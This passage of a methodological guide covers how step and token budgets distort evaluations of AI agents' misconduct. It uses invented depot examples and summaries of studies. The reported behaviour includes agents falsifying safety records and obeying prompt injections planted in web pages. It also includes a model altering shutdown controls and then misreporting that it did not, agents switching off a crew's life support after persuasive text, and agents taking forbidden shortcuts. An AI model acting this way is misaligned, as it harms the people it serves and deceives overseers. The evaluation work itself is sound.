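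**Giving up and running out of steps.** *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, where web pages and emails may contain malicious instructions. A run ends when the agent declares that it is done or has failed, or when it has taken 50 steps. One measure is the share of runs in which the agent completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. In tests where the attacker replaced one value with another, such as a colleague's email address, this share was 17.9% for an unprotected agent based on Qwen3.8-27B and 81.2% for one protected by a strict system called CaMeL-CUA.

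That measure combines all three endings. CaMeL-CUA also had no successful attacks, as its design is meant to guarantee. But because so many runs achieved nothing, the zero alone doesn't show how often the agent reached a point where an attack could have succeeded. An evaluator would need that number for a less strictly protected agent, whose safety depends on its own choices.

A run that ends at action 40 may have stopped while the agent still had useful work to do or while it was repeating itself. The share of actions that produce something new separates these cases fairly well. In May and colleagues' worst case, the agent made 681 inspections per run but saw only about 26 different items, so 96% of its inspections were repeats. In the depot, an agent that had opened 35 different files by action 40 was probably still on its way to the orders, whereas one that had opened the same five files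 seven times each probably was not.

Repetition alone doesn't show whether an agent is stuck or carefully checking its work. The software in the arithmetic study labelled any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck. This explained 12 of the 14 cases in which a human reviewer disagreed with that label.

**Agents that stopped trying before the run ended.** An agent can give up with most of its budget left, as happened in most of the incomplete runs on *BABA-Bench*. If the harness lets the run end there, the log shows a normal stop and low use of every budget. UK AISI's harness instead inserted a message asking the model to continue whenever a reply contained no tool call. It kept doing this even after some models had announced that the puzzle was impossible, asked the user for help or said goodbye. The log for such a run can end with "token limit", although the agent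 stopped trying long before. It helps to record the last step at which the agent called a tool that could have advanced the task.

### Reading runs and scanning them

Many of these cases are hard to distinguish using counts alone, so someone has to read some of the runs. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests picking runs that hit or came close to a limit, and successful runs that were suspiciously short. Reviewers can cover more runs by reading only the start and end of some of them, or about five turns on either side of an important moment. The end of a truncated run is the most useful part because it shows whether the agent was close to the decision.

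Ten runs from each cell is a small sample, but it catches common problems. If a broken tool had stopped 14 of B's 70 missing runs, ten runs chosen at random would include none of those 14 about 9% of the time. A sample of ten would usually miss a problem that affected only two of the 70.

The guide's seven steps are to define the purpose, organise the logs in a database, explore them, sharpen the question, build a scanner, validate it and use the results. A scanner is a program or language model that searches every log for a pattern. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues remove empty and incomplete runs while preparing the database, but they say that such exclusions should depend on the goal of the analysis. An evaluator looking for truncation needs the incomplete runs, and so should count how the runs ended before removing any.

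A scanner for reach can be simple if the software logged the manager's message. If it didn't, the evaluator may need a language model to recognise the request, and such scanners make mistakes:

- Dubois and colleagues first searched for refusals with keywords such as "sorry" and missed many, because models refuse in varied language. A language model did much better and agreed with human labels in 99.0% of 400 samples.
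- Kirgis and colleagues asked two language models to find faulty tasks in a benchmark of airline customer service. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, while the researchers' own review found 25. The models missed only one or two of those 25, but about a third of GPT-5's flags were wrong.
- UK AISI got more reliable results when its scanner read one message at a time than when it read whole runs. Scanning 90 failed runs cost about £30 for each statement that the scanner looked for, or about £300 in total.

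The evaluator should compare the scanner's labels with a human's, including on runs that the scanner did not flag. High agreement can be misleading when one answer is far more common. In the arithmetic study, the software and the reviewer agreed in 83% of cases about whether a model had checked its work. But the reviewer had answered "no" in 75 of 81 cases, so two judges who usually answered "no" without looking would also have agreed most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.29.

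The scanner also needs a label for runs that never reached the decision. Kirgis and colleagues measured how often simulated customers could talk an agent into breaking an airline's rules. Their scanner returned "match" if the agent gave in and "no match" otherwise, even if the customer never asked for anything forbidden. The score for resisting persuasion is 1 minus the rate of giving in, so those conversations count as resistance too.

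The effect is probably small in this case, because the simulated customer had instructions to push in all 13 tasks used. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. If that difference arose only because more of GPT-4 Turbo's runs got as far as a forbidden request, customers would have had to make such requests of it four times as often, which is unlikely when both models faced the same tasks. A third label, "never asked", would let readers check this.

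UK AISI recommends that evaluators look for evidence against their own results, check them by more than one method and publish the outcome of those checks. The table of endings by reach is small enough to print beside the main result, and readers can use it to recalculate the rate under whichever coding they prefer.

### What the agent would have done next

Even complete logs can't show how agent B would have answered the manager in its 70 missing runs. They may show that the orders were nearly ready at action 40, or that B had been careless with other records, which would help in judging whether these runs resemble the 30 that reached the request. B's last message may contain a plan, but that is only weak evidence of what B would have done under pressure from the manager.

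Repeating a truncated run with a larger budget doesn't recover its missing ending, because the new run may take a different path from the start. The arithmetic study ran 948 problems twice under identical conditions, with the models' randomness setting at zero. Mistral's two attempts were both right or both wrong on 99.0% of the problems, compared with only 92.1% for gpt-oss-20b. Agents in a simulation with dozens of choices could easily diverge more.

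If the software saved the full simulation state at the cutoff, the evaluator can resume from there. Resuming a single run ten times might produce three falsified records and seven refusals. That would suggest a 30% chance of falsification from that point, although B chose its first 40 actions under a different budget.

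## Outcome measures based on early events

An evaluator can prevent missing answers like those in agent B's 70 truncated runs by moving the decision to a point that every run reaches and scoring what the agent does there.

An anchor event is an early event that occurs in every run and that the evaluator uses to define an outcome measure. In the depot, the anchor event could be the arrival of the manager's message, and the measure would be whether the agent falsifies the record after that.

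### Conditions for an anchor event

Every run must encounter the event, or the evaluator again has to decide how to count the runs that missed it. An agent can come close to the event and still miss it. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether web-browsing agents obey instructions that an attacker has planted in a page, an attack called prompt injection. Its software sends the agent to the right page first. But one task only asks the agent to comment that someone is working on an issue, which it can do without reading the issue's description, where the attack is. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) therefore made the wording of the comment depend on what the description says.

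The environment must determine when the event happens, independently of the agent's pace. In the original depot, the manager sent the request once the orders were ready, so B delayed it by reading files. If the message always arrives with the fifth action, fast and slow agents receive it after the same number of actions. If an agent declares itself finished earlier, say after three actions, the software should still deliver the message, as a reply to the agent's closing statement.

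The log must record both the event and the response as commands or state changes, because agents' own accounts can be wrong. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro altered the controls that would have shut down a training job, then reported that it had avoided bypassing them.

The evaluator must choose the event before seeing any results. A 40-action log contains many events the evaluator could choose, such as the first file opened or the first message sent. If an evaluator compares two agents that behave identically on 20 independent events, there is a 64% chance that at least one comparison will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

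Finally, the event must be relevant to the behaviour of interest. The first file an agent opens is easy to log and occurs early, but it is a poor predictor of whether the agent will falsify a safety record. An evaluator who uses an indirect sign of misconduct should use some long runs with large budgets to check that the sign predicts the misconduct itself.

### Making sure the event comes before the limit

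The evaluator can guarantee that no limit comes first by adding up the worst case. Suppose the event arrives with step k, no step can cost more than c, a response can cost at most r, and the budget is B. Every run then has room for a response if:

k × c + r ≤ B

If some steps can use more of a resource than others, the sum of the steps' maximum usage replaces k × c. The condition has to hold for every limit on the run.

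In the depot, each action counts as 1 toward the limit of 40. The message arrives with action 5 and falsifying the record takes two actions, for a total of 7, far below the limit. The message could arrive as late as action 38 and still leave time to falsify the record, but not to read anything first. If the evaluator wants to allow 15 actions for reading and responding, the message must arrive by action 25.

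The same calculation works for an in-world resource. Suppose an agent starts with 20 units of energy and can lose at most 3 per turn. It could lose up to 18 units in six turns and 21 in seven, so the evaluator can guarantee its survival only through turn 6. If the response takes a turn of its own, the event must come no later than turn 5. An agent that normally loses 1 unit per turn would last much longer, but the guarantee has to cover the agents that lose energy fastest, since they may also behave differently. In a simulation where agents can steal from each other, the maximum loss must include theft.

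When a budget is measured in tokens, there is no natural limit on how much of it one step can use. A model may write 200 tokens before one action and 20,000 before the next, so it could use up a budget of 60,000 output tokens before its fifth action. The evaluator therefore has to cap the tokens in each step. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* allowed at most 1,024 output tokens per turn. Under that cap, five steps and a two-step response use at most 7,168.

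If the budget also counts input tokens, tool results need a cap too, because later calls include them. If the prompt has 2,000 tokens and each step adds at most 5,000 tokens of reply and tool output, call j uses at most 2,000 + 5,000 × j tokens. The first seven calls therefore use at most 7 × 2,000 + 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 7) = 154,000 tokens.

A cap on the length of each reply can also hide the behaviour under test. If a model needs 3,000 tokens of reasoning before it acts, a cap of 1,024 will cut off its reply before the action. The evaluator should set the cap well above the length of an ordinary reply and log every reply that hits it.

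### The depot with an early request

Suppose the evaluator reruns the invented depot test with the manager's message arriving at action 5 in every run. All 200 runs now include the request and leave the agent 35 actions after it.

| Invented depot example | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Runs that reach the request | 100 | 100 |
| Runs in which the agent falsifies the record | 21 | 38 |
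| Rate | 21% | 38% |

B falsifies the record more often than A, by 17 percentage points. The uncertainty follows from the usual formula for the difference between two proportions:

- standard error = √(0.21 × 0.79/100 + 0.38 × 0.62/100) ≈ 6.3 points
- 95% interval = 17 ± 1.96 × 6.3, or about 5 to 29 points

With no runs missing, there is no need for worst-case bounds, and the only uncertainty left is sampling error.

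The test has changed, so the new figures are not corrected versions of the old ones. At action 5, an agent has done little of its work, has less to lose by refusing, and knows less about the depot. The 38% is for B's response to an early request, and B might respond differently to the same request once the orders are ready.

### A random fault in the first call

The calculator study, *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, illustrates how much the choice of event can matter. The obvious way to measure how much the calculator's 15% fault rate lowered accuracy is to compare runs that had a fault with runs that had none. For nemotron-3-ultra, this gives an accuracy gap of about 26 percentage points.

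But a run with more calls has more chances of a fault. The probability of at least one is 28% with two calls and 96% with twenty. Agents often make many calls when they are stuck, so the runs with faults include most of the runs that were going badly anyway. An invented example shows how large a gap this can create even when faults have no effect on accuracy:

| Invented example | Runs | Accuracy | Runs with a fault | Runs without a fault |
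| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy problems, 2 calls each | 500 | 95% | 139 | 361 |
| Hard problems, 20 calls each | 500 | 60% | 481 | 19 |
| Accuracy of the whole group | | | 68% | 93% |

The 25-point gap comes entirely from the hard problems, which nearly all fall into the group with faults.

The study instead compared runs by whether the *first* calculator call was faulty. Chance decides this before the runs diverge, so both groups should contain a similar mix of easy and hard problems. Nemotron-3-ultra's accuracy was 87.7% when the first call was correct and 79.3% when it was faulty, a gap of 8.4 points instead of 26. This is the effect of a fault in the first call alone, since later calls could be faulty in both groups. For the other models, the gap ranged from about 5 points for Gemma-4-31B, where the interval includes zero, to 54 for Llama-3.1-70B.

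The first call is also a good anchor event because the harness required a tool call on the first turn, so the agent's pace could not delay it. Of the 340 server errors that ended Mistral-Large-3-675B's runs, 319 came before the calculator had returned anything. Those 319 errors could not depend on whether the first result was faulty, so losing those runs makes the comparison less precise but does not bias it.

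### Why conditioning on later events misleads

A behavioural test can go wrong in the same way. In the depot scenario with the early request, an agent must open the inspection file before falsifying it, so an evaluator might compare only the runs in which the agent opened the file.

| Invented depot example | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in which the agent opens the file | 25 | 76 |
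| Runs in which it then falsifies the record | 21 | 38 |
| Rate among runs that open the file | 84% | 50% |

A now looks worse than B, although A falsified the record in 21 of 100 runs and B in 38. A rarely opens the file unless it is about to edit it, while B reads nearly everything, so the comparison is between a small group of A's worst runs and most of B's runs.

Whether an agent opens the file, replies to the manager or reaches the tenth turn depends on how it responds to the request. If an evaluator keeps only the runs in which such an event occurred, the groups are no longer comparable, even if the evaluator assigned agents to conditions at random. These events can still serve as outcomes, as long as every run stays in the denominator.

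### Commands and deaths in a lunar habitat

*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026) measured how agents behaved after a fixed event in a simulated lunar habitat. An agent operates life support for four crew members, under instructions to keep them alive. A run lasts up to 24 shifts of four simulated hours each. For the first six shifts, incoming messages contain only truthful readings. From the seventh, they also contain text arguing that keeping the crew alive is not the agent's job.

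Each shift starts at a time set by the simulation's clock, so the agent can't delay this text by working slowly. Each shift also has its own cap on tool calls, so heavy use early in the run doesn't reduce the number available later. Habdank raised this cap from 12 to 32 for newer models because GPT-6 kept reaching it. The change does not explain why GPT-6 behaved better than GPT-5.6, because the two models already differed under the old cap. In those runs, when instructed to trust the channel carrying the text, GPT-5.6 switched off life support in 10 of 11 runs and GPT-6 in 1 of 11.

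The study counts shutdowns, meaning commands that switch off life-support equipment, and reports deaths separately. Crew health in the simulation is partly random, so crew members occasionally die even when the habitat is working. Of 590 full-length runs without a shutdown, 19 had at least one death, and in 5 of those the first death came before the persuasive text arrived.

The number of deaths also depends on how much of the run is left when the agent acts. With the trusted channel, Grok 4.7 switched off life support in all six runs and never restored it. In two runs it did so in shifts 8 and 9, and the whole crew died. In the other four it did so in shift 15, and one crew member died in three of them and nobody died in the fourth. The agent stopped protecting the crew in all six runs, but the four with later shutdowns may have ended before the air became fatal.

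A measure based on commands can also be too narrow. In 20 of the 627 runs exposed to the text, the agent switched off other equipment without a shutdown, and the air became markedly worse in two of these. Adding those two runs would not have changed any of Habdank's comparisons.

Researchers can check incomplete runs in the same way, because a command stays in the log even if the run later stops early. An automated reviewer excluded 173 of 893 runs for technical reasons, and 31 of those had already received the text. Including these 31 would have added only six shutdowns.

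### First acts that agents later reverse

The main objection to early measures is that agents sometimes reverse their first act. Under the main attack, an agent switched off life support in 90 runs. A count of first acts treats these runs alike, but in 45 of them the agent later restored life support. In 26 of those 45, the agent switched it off again, and in 16 of those 26 it stayed off until the end.

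A first act can even point to a different ranking from the final state. Habdank gave two models the same three versions of the text, through a channel that the instructions described as messages from peers:

| Model | Runs | Switched off life support | Life support off at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19 | 10 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 7 | 7 |

GPT-5.6 Luna gave in more often, and Grok 4.6 more often left life support off, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The model families differed much more clearly in how often they reversed a shutdown. Across all versions of the main attack, GPT-5.6 agents did so in 39 of 48 runs, compared with 1 of 36 for Grok agents.

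An evaluator can answer the objection by reporting the first act and its persistence separately. The first act shows whether the agent will take the harmful action at all, which matters most when the harm is immediate or irreversible. Persistence shows whether it continues once the consequences are visible. The habitat study reports whether the agent ever issued a shutdown, whether one was in force at the end of at least one shift, and whether one was in force at the end of the run.

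The evaluator should decide beforehand which of these is the main measure. In a comparison test, the agents were given similar text that called only for skipping a redundant check. Under the trusted channel, GPT-5.6 agents switched off life support at some point in 16 of 17 runs but skipped the check in only 5 of 17. At the end of the run, the figures were 1 of 17 for life support and 3 of 17 for the check. The first measure suggests that the agents protected the check more than they protected the crew, but the second does not. Habdank chose all the statistical tests after seeing the data and describes them as exploratory.

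Measuring persistence also takes up part of the budget. An agent that switches off life support in shift 8 has 16 more shifts to reverse the decision, but one that does so in shift 20 has only four. To compare agents fairly, the evaluator should follow each one for the same number of steps after its first act. In the depot, 5 actions before the message, 15 to respond and 15 of follow-up add up to 35, which is within the budget of 40. If some runs break off during the follow-up, a Kaplan-Meier curve can estimate when agents first reverse themselves.

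The log should also record what happened just before a reversal. In one version of the attack, the persuasive text later included an instruction to keep life support running. Grok agents restored life support 17 times under this version, always in the shift when that instruction arrived, so they may have been obeying the latest message. Under the main attack, GPT-5.6 agents restored it after 20% of high carbon dioxide readings and 7% of low ones, which is better evidence that they were correcting themselves.

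### Attempts and completed attacks

Many kinds of harm take several steps, so an evaluator can score either the agent's first move towards the harm or the finished result. A budget is more likely to prevent the finished result. Evtimov and colleagues report both. One measure records whether the planted instructions diverted the agent from the user's task, and the other whether it achieved the attacker's goal. *Heads of Security* (2026) gives the number of test cases as 84, so the published percentages correspond to these counts:

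| Model | Diverted, of 84 | Achieved the attacker's goal, of 84 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o1 | 72 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 43 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 1 |

The attacks diverted Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than twice as often as GPT-4o, but the two models differed by only two completed attacks, which could easily be chance. Evtimov and colleagues call the low completion rates "security by incompetence". Some later work, such as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), counts an attack as successful once it has diverted the agent, even if the agent never does what the attacker wanted.

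*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a whole computer. In attacks that used a forum page to steal the user's files, GPT-4o attempted 88.3% and completed none. Operator, an OpenAI agent with built-in safety checks, also completed none but attempted only 8.3%. To steal a file, the agent must find it, copy it and send it somewhere. In attacks through the same forum where one command was often enough, such as deleting a file, GPT-4o attempted 95.2% and completed 90.5%.

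Equal completion rates can also have different causes. In a harder version of the test, where agents first had to find the page containing the attack, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 each completed 25 of 50 attacks. In its other 25 cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to find the page 15 times, ignored the attack 3 times and tried but failed to carry it out 7 times. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the attack in all 25 of its other cases and followed only the user's instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet might therefore have completed more attacks if it had been more skilful.

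A gap between attempts and completions can have causes other than incompetence. In *ANGLER* (2026), agents engaged with malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of cases and completed the attacker's goal in 17.1%, and the paper notes that an agent may abandon the malicious path partway. Some newer models rarely engaged at all. Across four kinds of attack, including pop-ups, Claude Sonnet 5.5 engaged in at most 2.3% of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in at most 5.4%. But direct prompt injection achieved the attacker's goal in about a third of cases with each model, so a low engagement rate for one kind of attack is weak evidence about how a model will respond to another.

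Attempts are harder to score than completed attacks. Liao and colleagues detect completed attacks with programs that inspect the computer's state, but use a language model to recognise attempts. They criticise an earlier benchmark for relying on a language model as judge, because the injected text could mislead the judge as well as the agent. The problem is smaller if the evaluator defines the attempt as a specific command, such as opening the file that the attacker wants.

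Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues distinguish conduct from task completion. Each of their seven tasks has an official route and a shortcut that, in most versions, violates policy. Their software records separately whether the agent tried the official route, whether that route worked, whether the agent took the shortcut and whether it finished the task. In one task, the agent must prevent a shortage in a cloud-computing budget without taking another team's credits. With the official route blocked, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished, while GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits anyway and would have scored higher on completion alone.

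### What early measures miss

An agent's first action can come too early to show whether it will break the rules. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that agents usually tried the official route first and took the shortcut only after that route had stalled. A measure based on the first route chosen would therefore have recorded many of the eventual violations as compliance. Blocking the official route raised shortcut use by 15.7 percentage points, so the refusal or error message an agent receives when the route is closed would be a better event to measure from. The evaluator could put that message in the agent's first input so that every run includes it.

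Short observation windows also miss behaviour that develops slowly. Under the trusted channel in the lunar habitat, Grok 4.6 had switched off life support by the end of shift 8 in 7 of 8 runs, and Grok 4.7 in 1 of 6. By the end, both models had done so in every run. An evaluator who looked only at the first two shifts of persuasion would have concluded that the newer model was much safer. With another version of the text, 11 of 20 shutdowns came after the agent had received at least ten persuasive messages.

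An evaluator can partly address this by presenting the same choice at a randomly chosen time in each run. In the depot, a message at action 5, 15 or 30 would always leave the agent enough actions to respond. If agents falsified the record more often at action 30, the evaluator would know that the longer history mattered, but not which part of it. The software would have to deliver the message even if the agent had already declared its work finished. Otherwise, the groups assigned later messages would lose the runs in which agents finished fastest.

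Outcome measures based on early events can't detect behaviour that depends on a longer history than one run provides. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues list short-term objectives and the absence of long-running memory among the limits of their benchmark. Such a benchmark can't show whether an agent that slightly exceeds its authority in its first week goes further after a month without objections.

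## How to set budgets so that the decision is reached

Delivering the manager's request at action 5 gets every run in the invented depot to the decision. But an evaluator may want to know how agents behave once the orders are ready, and that moment comes late. The main remedies for a late decision differ in what they fix and what they cost:

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
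| Size the budget from the shortest route and from pilot runs | Caps too low for an ordinary run | Pilot runs with the slowest agent |
| Run at several budgets and publish the curve | Doubt about whether the cap shaped the result | Long runs for every agent |
| Reserve part of the budget for the decision | Runs that spend everything on earlier work | Some agents decide with their work unfinished |
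| Start the run at the decision | Low reach, whatever its cause | The agent gets a history it didn't produce |

### Sizing the budget from the shortest route

*DetourBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents search linked records in fields such as finance and customs, has an explicit rule for budgets. Each task is small enough for a program to search every possible sequence of actions and find the shortest one that succeeds. The designers also record the length of a route that opens everything an agent needs for an informed decision. The budget is 1.5 times the longer of the two, rounded up:

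budget = ⌈1.5 × max(shortest route, informed route)⌉

If the longer route takes 12 actions, the agent gets 18. The formula includes the informed route because an agent could sometimes succeed faster by guessing, and a cap based on a lucky guess would leave too few actions to read the evidence. In the published tasks, the two routes are always the same length because an agent can't finish without opening the required records.

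Five models attempted 25 tasks three times each, and 99 of the 375 runs failed. In 95 of those failures, the agent had used up its budget. About half of these runs (47) ended within two actions of the goal. Only 7.6% of their actions were invalid or repeated, so most of the agents were not looping. On average they had covered 77% of the distance to the goal with 1.5 times the minimum number of actions for the whole task, so at the same pace they would have needed about twice the minimum to finish. This is a rough extrapolation, and the researchers did not vary the budget multiplier, so nobody knows how many of the 95 runs would have succeeded with a larger budget.

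The cap also affects the benchmark's efficiency score, which is the length of the shortest route divided by the number of actions used, calculated only for successful runs. An agent that needs more than 1.5 times the minimum number of actions hits the cap and counts as a failure, so no successful run on these tasks can score much below 0.67. The published averages, 0.80 to 0.89, therefore leave out the least efficient runs.

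A single cap for tasks of different lengths is generous for some and tight for others. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, with a cap of 1,500 actions per level. That is 2.6 times the largest human baseline for a level, 578 actions, but it would be 50 times the baseline for a level that takes a person 30 actions. The benchmark has no hard limit per level. Rodionov says his cap may have been restrictive for some games and recommends a higher one for evaluations that aim to maximise performance.

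The shortest route to the decision gives only a minimum for the budget. Suppose an agent who knew the invented depot well could reach the manager's request in 20 actions. Multiplying that by 1.5 would give a budget of 30, which is even stricter than the 40 that stopped agent B in 70 of its 100 runs. The evaluator therefore needs pilot runs with the slowest agent, in the slowest experimental condition and with a very loose cap, to see when the agent reaches the request.

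A budget equal to the number of actions the slowest of n pilot runs needs will be enough for n/(n + 1) of later runs on average, or about 95% if n is 20. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that the budget covers at least 90% of later runs needs 29 pilot runs, because the chance that all 29 fall within the fastest 90% is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. If the slowest of the 29 gets the request at action 120, and the evaluator wants to leave 15 actions for the response, the budget should be 135.

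Budgets based on pilot runs should account for the runs that never finish, because these are the most likely to need a larger budget. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each model used without a budget and then allowed it 20% or 80% of its own average. This puts models with different working styles under similar pressure, which a common cap would not. The average includes only completed runs, excluding any that hit a safety cap. That is reasonable for a study of how agents behave under pressure, but an evaluator who wants slow runs to reach a decision has to count the unfinished ones too.

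Shortening the route to the decision sometimes takes fewer resources than raising the budget. In another *DetourBench* experiment, four models had to find the version of a legal provision that applied on a particular date. Half the runs included a sentence pointing to the tool for this, and the other half had the same tool without the sentence. Across 960 runs, removing the sentence lowered use of the tool by 63 percentage points and success by 41, and agents read 2.9 more irrelevant provisions per run. In the depot, one line telling agents where to find the stock files might save B more actions than a larger budget would add. The evaluator would have to give that line to every agent, and the results would then apply less well to workplaces where nobody explains the filing system.

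### Running at several budgets

A pilot shows whether a budget is large enough for most runs, but not how the result changes with the budget. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI varied the token budget from low to high on tests of cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic knowledge and healthcare.

Agents solved about 8% of the institute's own cybersecurity tasks only when they had budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering by about 25%. For the best models tested, the estimated 80% time horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. An 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

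A tight cap affects long tasks first. In software engineering and cybersecurity, the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a person needs, or somewhat more slowly. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. In a test of behaviour, doubling the work before the decision could therefore require up to twice as many tokens, though tasks vary widely and AISI has checked the relationship only in these two fields.

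More tokens didn't help on the healthcare test, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The institute is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by testing whether more tokens still let a model solve harder tasks.

These are all measures of capability. For conduct, the evaluator needs at least two curves, one for reach and one for the rate of misconduct among runs that reach the decision. Suppose that agent B gets 160 actions in each of 100 runs, and that the evaluator checks what had happened by action 20, 40, 80 and 160:

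| Invented depot example, agent B | By action 20 | By action 40 | By action 80 | By action 160 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that reach the request | 5 | 30 | 90 | 98 |
| Runs in which B falsifies the record | 2 | 12 | 30 | 33 |
| Rate among runs that reach the request | 40% | 40% | 33% | 34% |
| Worst-case bounds | 2% to 97% | 12% to 82% | 30% to 40% | 33% to 35% |

Raising the budget from 40 to 160 actions nearly triples the number of falsifications observed, although agent B becomes no more willing to falsify. The rate among runs that reach the request falls slightly, because the runs that reach it early falsify a little more often than the rest. With 80 actions, B's lowest possible rate (30%) is already above agent A's highest possible rate with 40 actions (28%), which settles the ranking that the 40-action test left open, apart from sampling error. Doubling the budget again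 narrows the bounds but changes little else.

One set of long runs can provide results for several budgets if evaluators record what the agent had done by each cutoff. This takes less compute than running each budget separately, and it prevents random variation between runs from affecting the comparison. Anything an agent has done by action 40 it has also done by action 160, so the number of runs that show a given behaviour can't fall as the budget grows. The method assumes that the agent would have acted the same way under a smaller budget, which is plausible only if it doesn't know the limit. It also can't show the effect of a cap on the length of each reply, since such a cap changes what the agent writes from the first turn.

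Separate runs at each budget are noisier. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, one unlucky run of nemotron-3-ultra with 50 steps made both larger budgets and a smaller one look helpful. With 1,024 tokens per turn, the model's first runs solved 23 of 30 problems with 25 steps, 21 with 50 and 24 with 150.

Averaged over three runs, the scores were 25.0, 25.0 and 26.3. The study compared five combinations of step and token limits with the 50-step setting, and only one comparison had a p-value below 0.05 (0.039). With five comparisons, a common correction lowers the threshold to 0.01, so even that result may be due to chance. The other model, gpt-oss-120b, solved 27 to 29 problems in every setting.

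### When a larger budget changes little

A larger budget doesn't help an agent that has run out of ideas. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) asked a GPT-5 agent to improve on published methods in five machine-learning tasks, giving each run 12 hours and $10. They then resumed the best of three runs on each task with another 12 hours and $10. The extra budget did not produce better outcomes, and the agent spent much of it on retries.

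Progress usually levelled off after about nine hours, which the researchers link to the agent losing track of its work as its context filled up. If so, the context window was what limited progress, and raising the other two limits could not help. The experiment also covers only five runs, each the best of its group, so it provides little evidence about the runs that had gone badly.

An agent's conduct may keep changing as its budget grows, even after its skill score has levelled off. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that agents usually took a forbidden shortcut only after the official route had stalled. Twelve hours of failed retries might not improve an agent's research results but still give it many more reasons to cheat.

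*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) reports a more mixed result. Agents had to label millions of items, such as product listings, on a budget far too small to send each item to a language model. A good agent would instead build something that needs little compute, such as a small classifier. Of 60 runs, 21 ended because the agent ran out of tokens, and the researchers repeated those 21 without enforcing the limit. Before the reruns, 48 of the 60 runs scored clearly below what the same model achieved when it labelled items one at a time, compared with 47 afterwards.

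That count does not show how large some of the improvements were. On detecting AI-written documents, Claude Opus 5's average over two runs rose from 0.713 to 0.929. A run that delivers nothing scores 0.5 on this task, so the original average is consistent with one run that delivered nothing and one that scored about 0.93. If so, the limit stopped the model from submitting its work in the first of these runs, and that run's score reflected almost none of its ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled on one task but stayed at about half of its one-at-a-time score on another.

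Repeating only the runs that hit the limit introduces a bias. A run that went badly will often go better the second time by luck, so some of the improvement may not come from the larger budget. Replacing only the runs interrupted by technical faults would also tend to raise the average, because struggling agents take longer and longer runs are more likely to be interrupted. Rodionov avoided this bias by discarding all 25 games and starting again if any one of them failed irrecoverably, which happened once. An evaluator who suspects a budget effect can likewise rerun everything with the larger budget, or resume the stopped runs from a saved state.

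### Reserving budget for the decision

If an agent tends to use its whole budget, the evaluator can withhold part of it until the decision. Wang and colleagues do something similar for submitting answers. Their agents work on six problems with a shared budget of actions. When the budget runs out, the software blocks further problem-solving actions but still lets the agent submit what it has. In Sonthalia and colleagues' study, the software stopped the agent when it hit the token limit. This happened in 21 runs, eight of which had delivered no output file.

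In the depot, the evaluator could divide the 40 actions into 25 for work and 15 for the decision. The manager's request would arrive when the orders are ready or after action 25, whichever comes first. Every agent would then have 15 actions to respond. Unlike a message at action 5, this lets fast agents finish their work first.

The drawback is that a slow agent like B would often get the request with its orders half done, and might answer differently for that reason. The log should therefore record which of the two conditions triggered the message, so that readers can compare agents in the same situation. The request must also make sense in both cases, because "now that the orders are ready" would confuse an agent that is still preparing them.

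As with an early message, the reserve has to cover every limit on the run, tokens and context included.

The same idea helps when one run contains several decisions. Wang and colleagues looked at problems that a model's separate attempts suggested it could solve within the shared budget. When the budget was tightest, the most common reason models missed these problems was that they had used the budget on the others. An evaluator who puts three tempting requests into one run should give each its own allowance. Otherwise, the result for the third will depend on how much the agent used on the first two.

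### Starting the run at the decision

An evaluator can also remove the work that comes before the decision. Web-agent tests like Evtimov and colleagues' already do this by opening the page that contains the attack before the agent takes over. In Liao and colleagues' harder test, where agents had to find the page themselves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 completed the same number of attacks, but among the runs that found the page, the rates were 71% and 50% respectively. A test that started on the page would probably have shown a difference between the two models.

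Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, used three levels of realism to test whether phone-operating agents carry out harmful requests:

| Level | What the agent does | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single step | Responds once to the request | 1,381 |
| Recorded traces | Chooses an action at each step of a run recorded on a real phone | 144 |
| Real device | Carries out the whole task on a phone | 50 |

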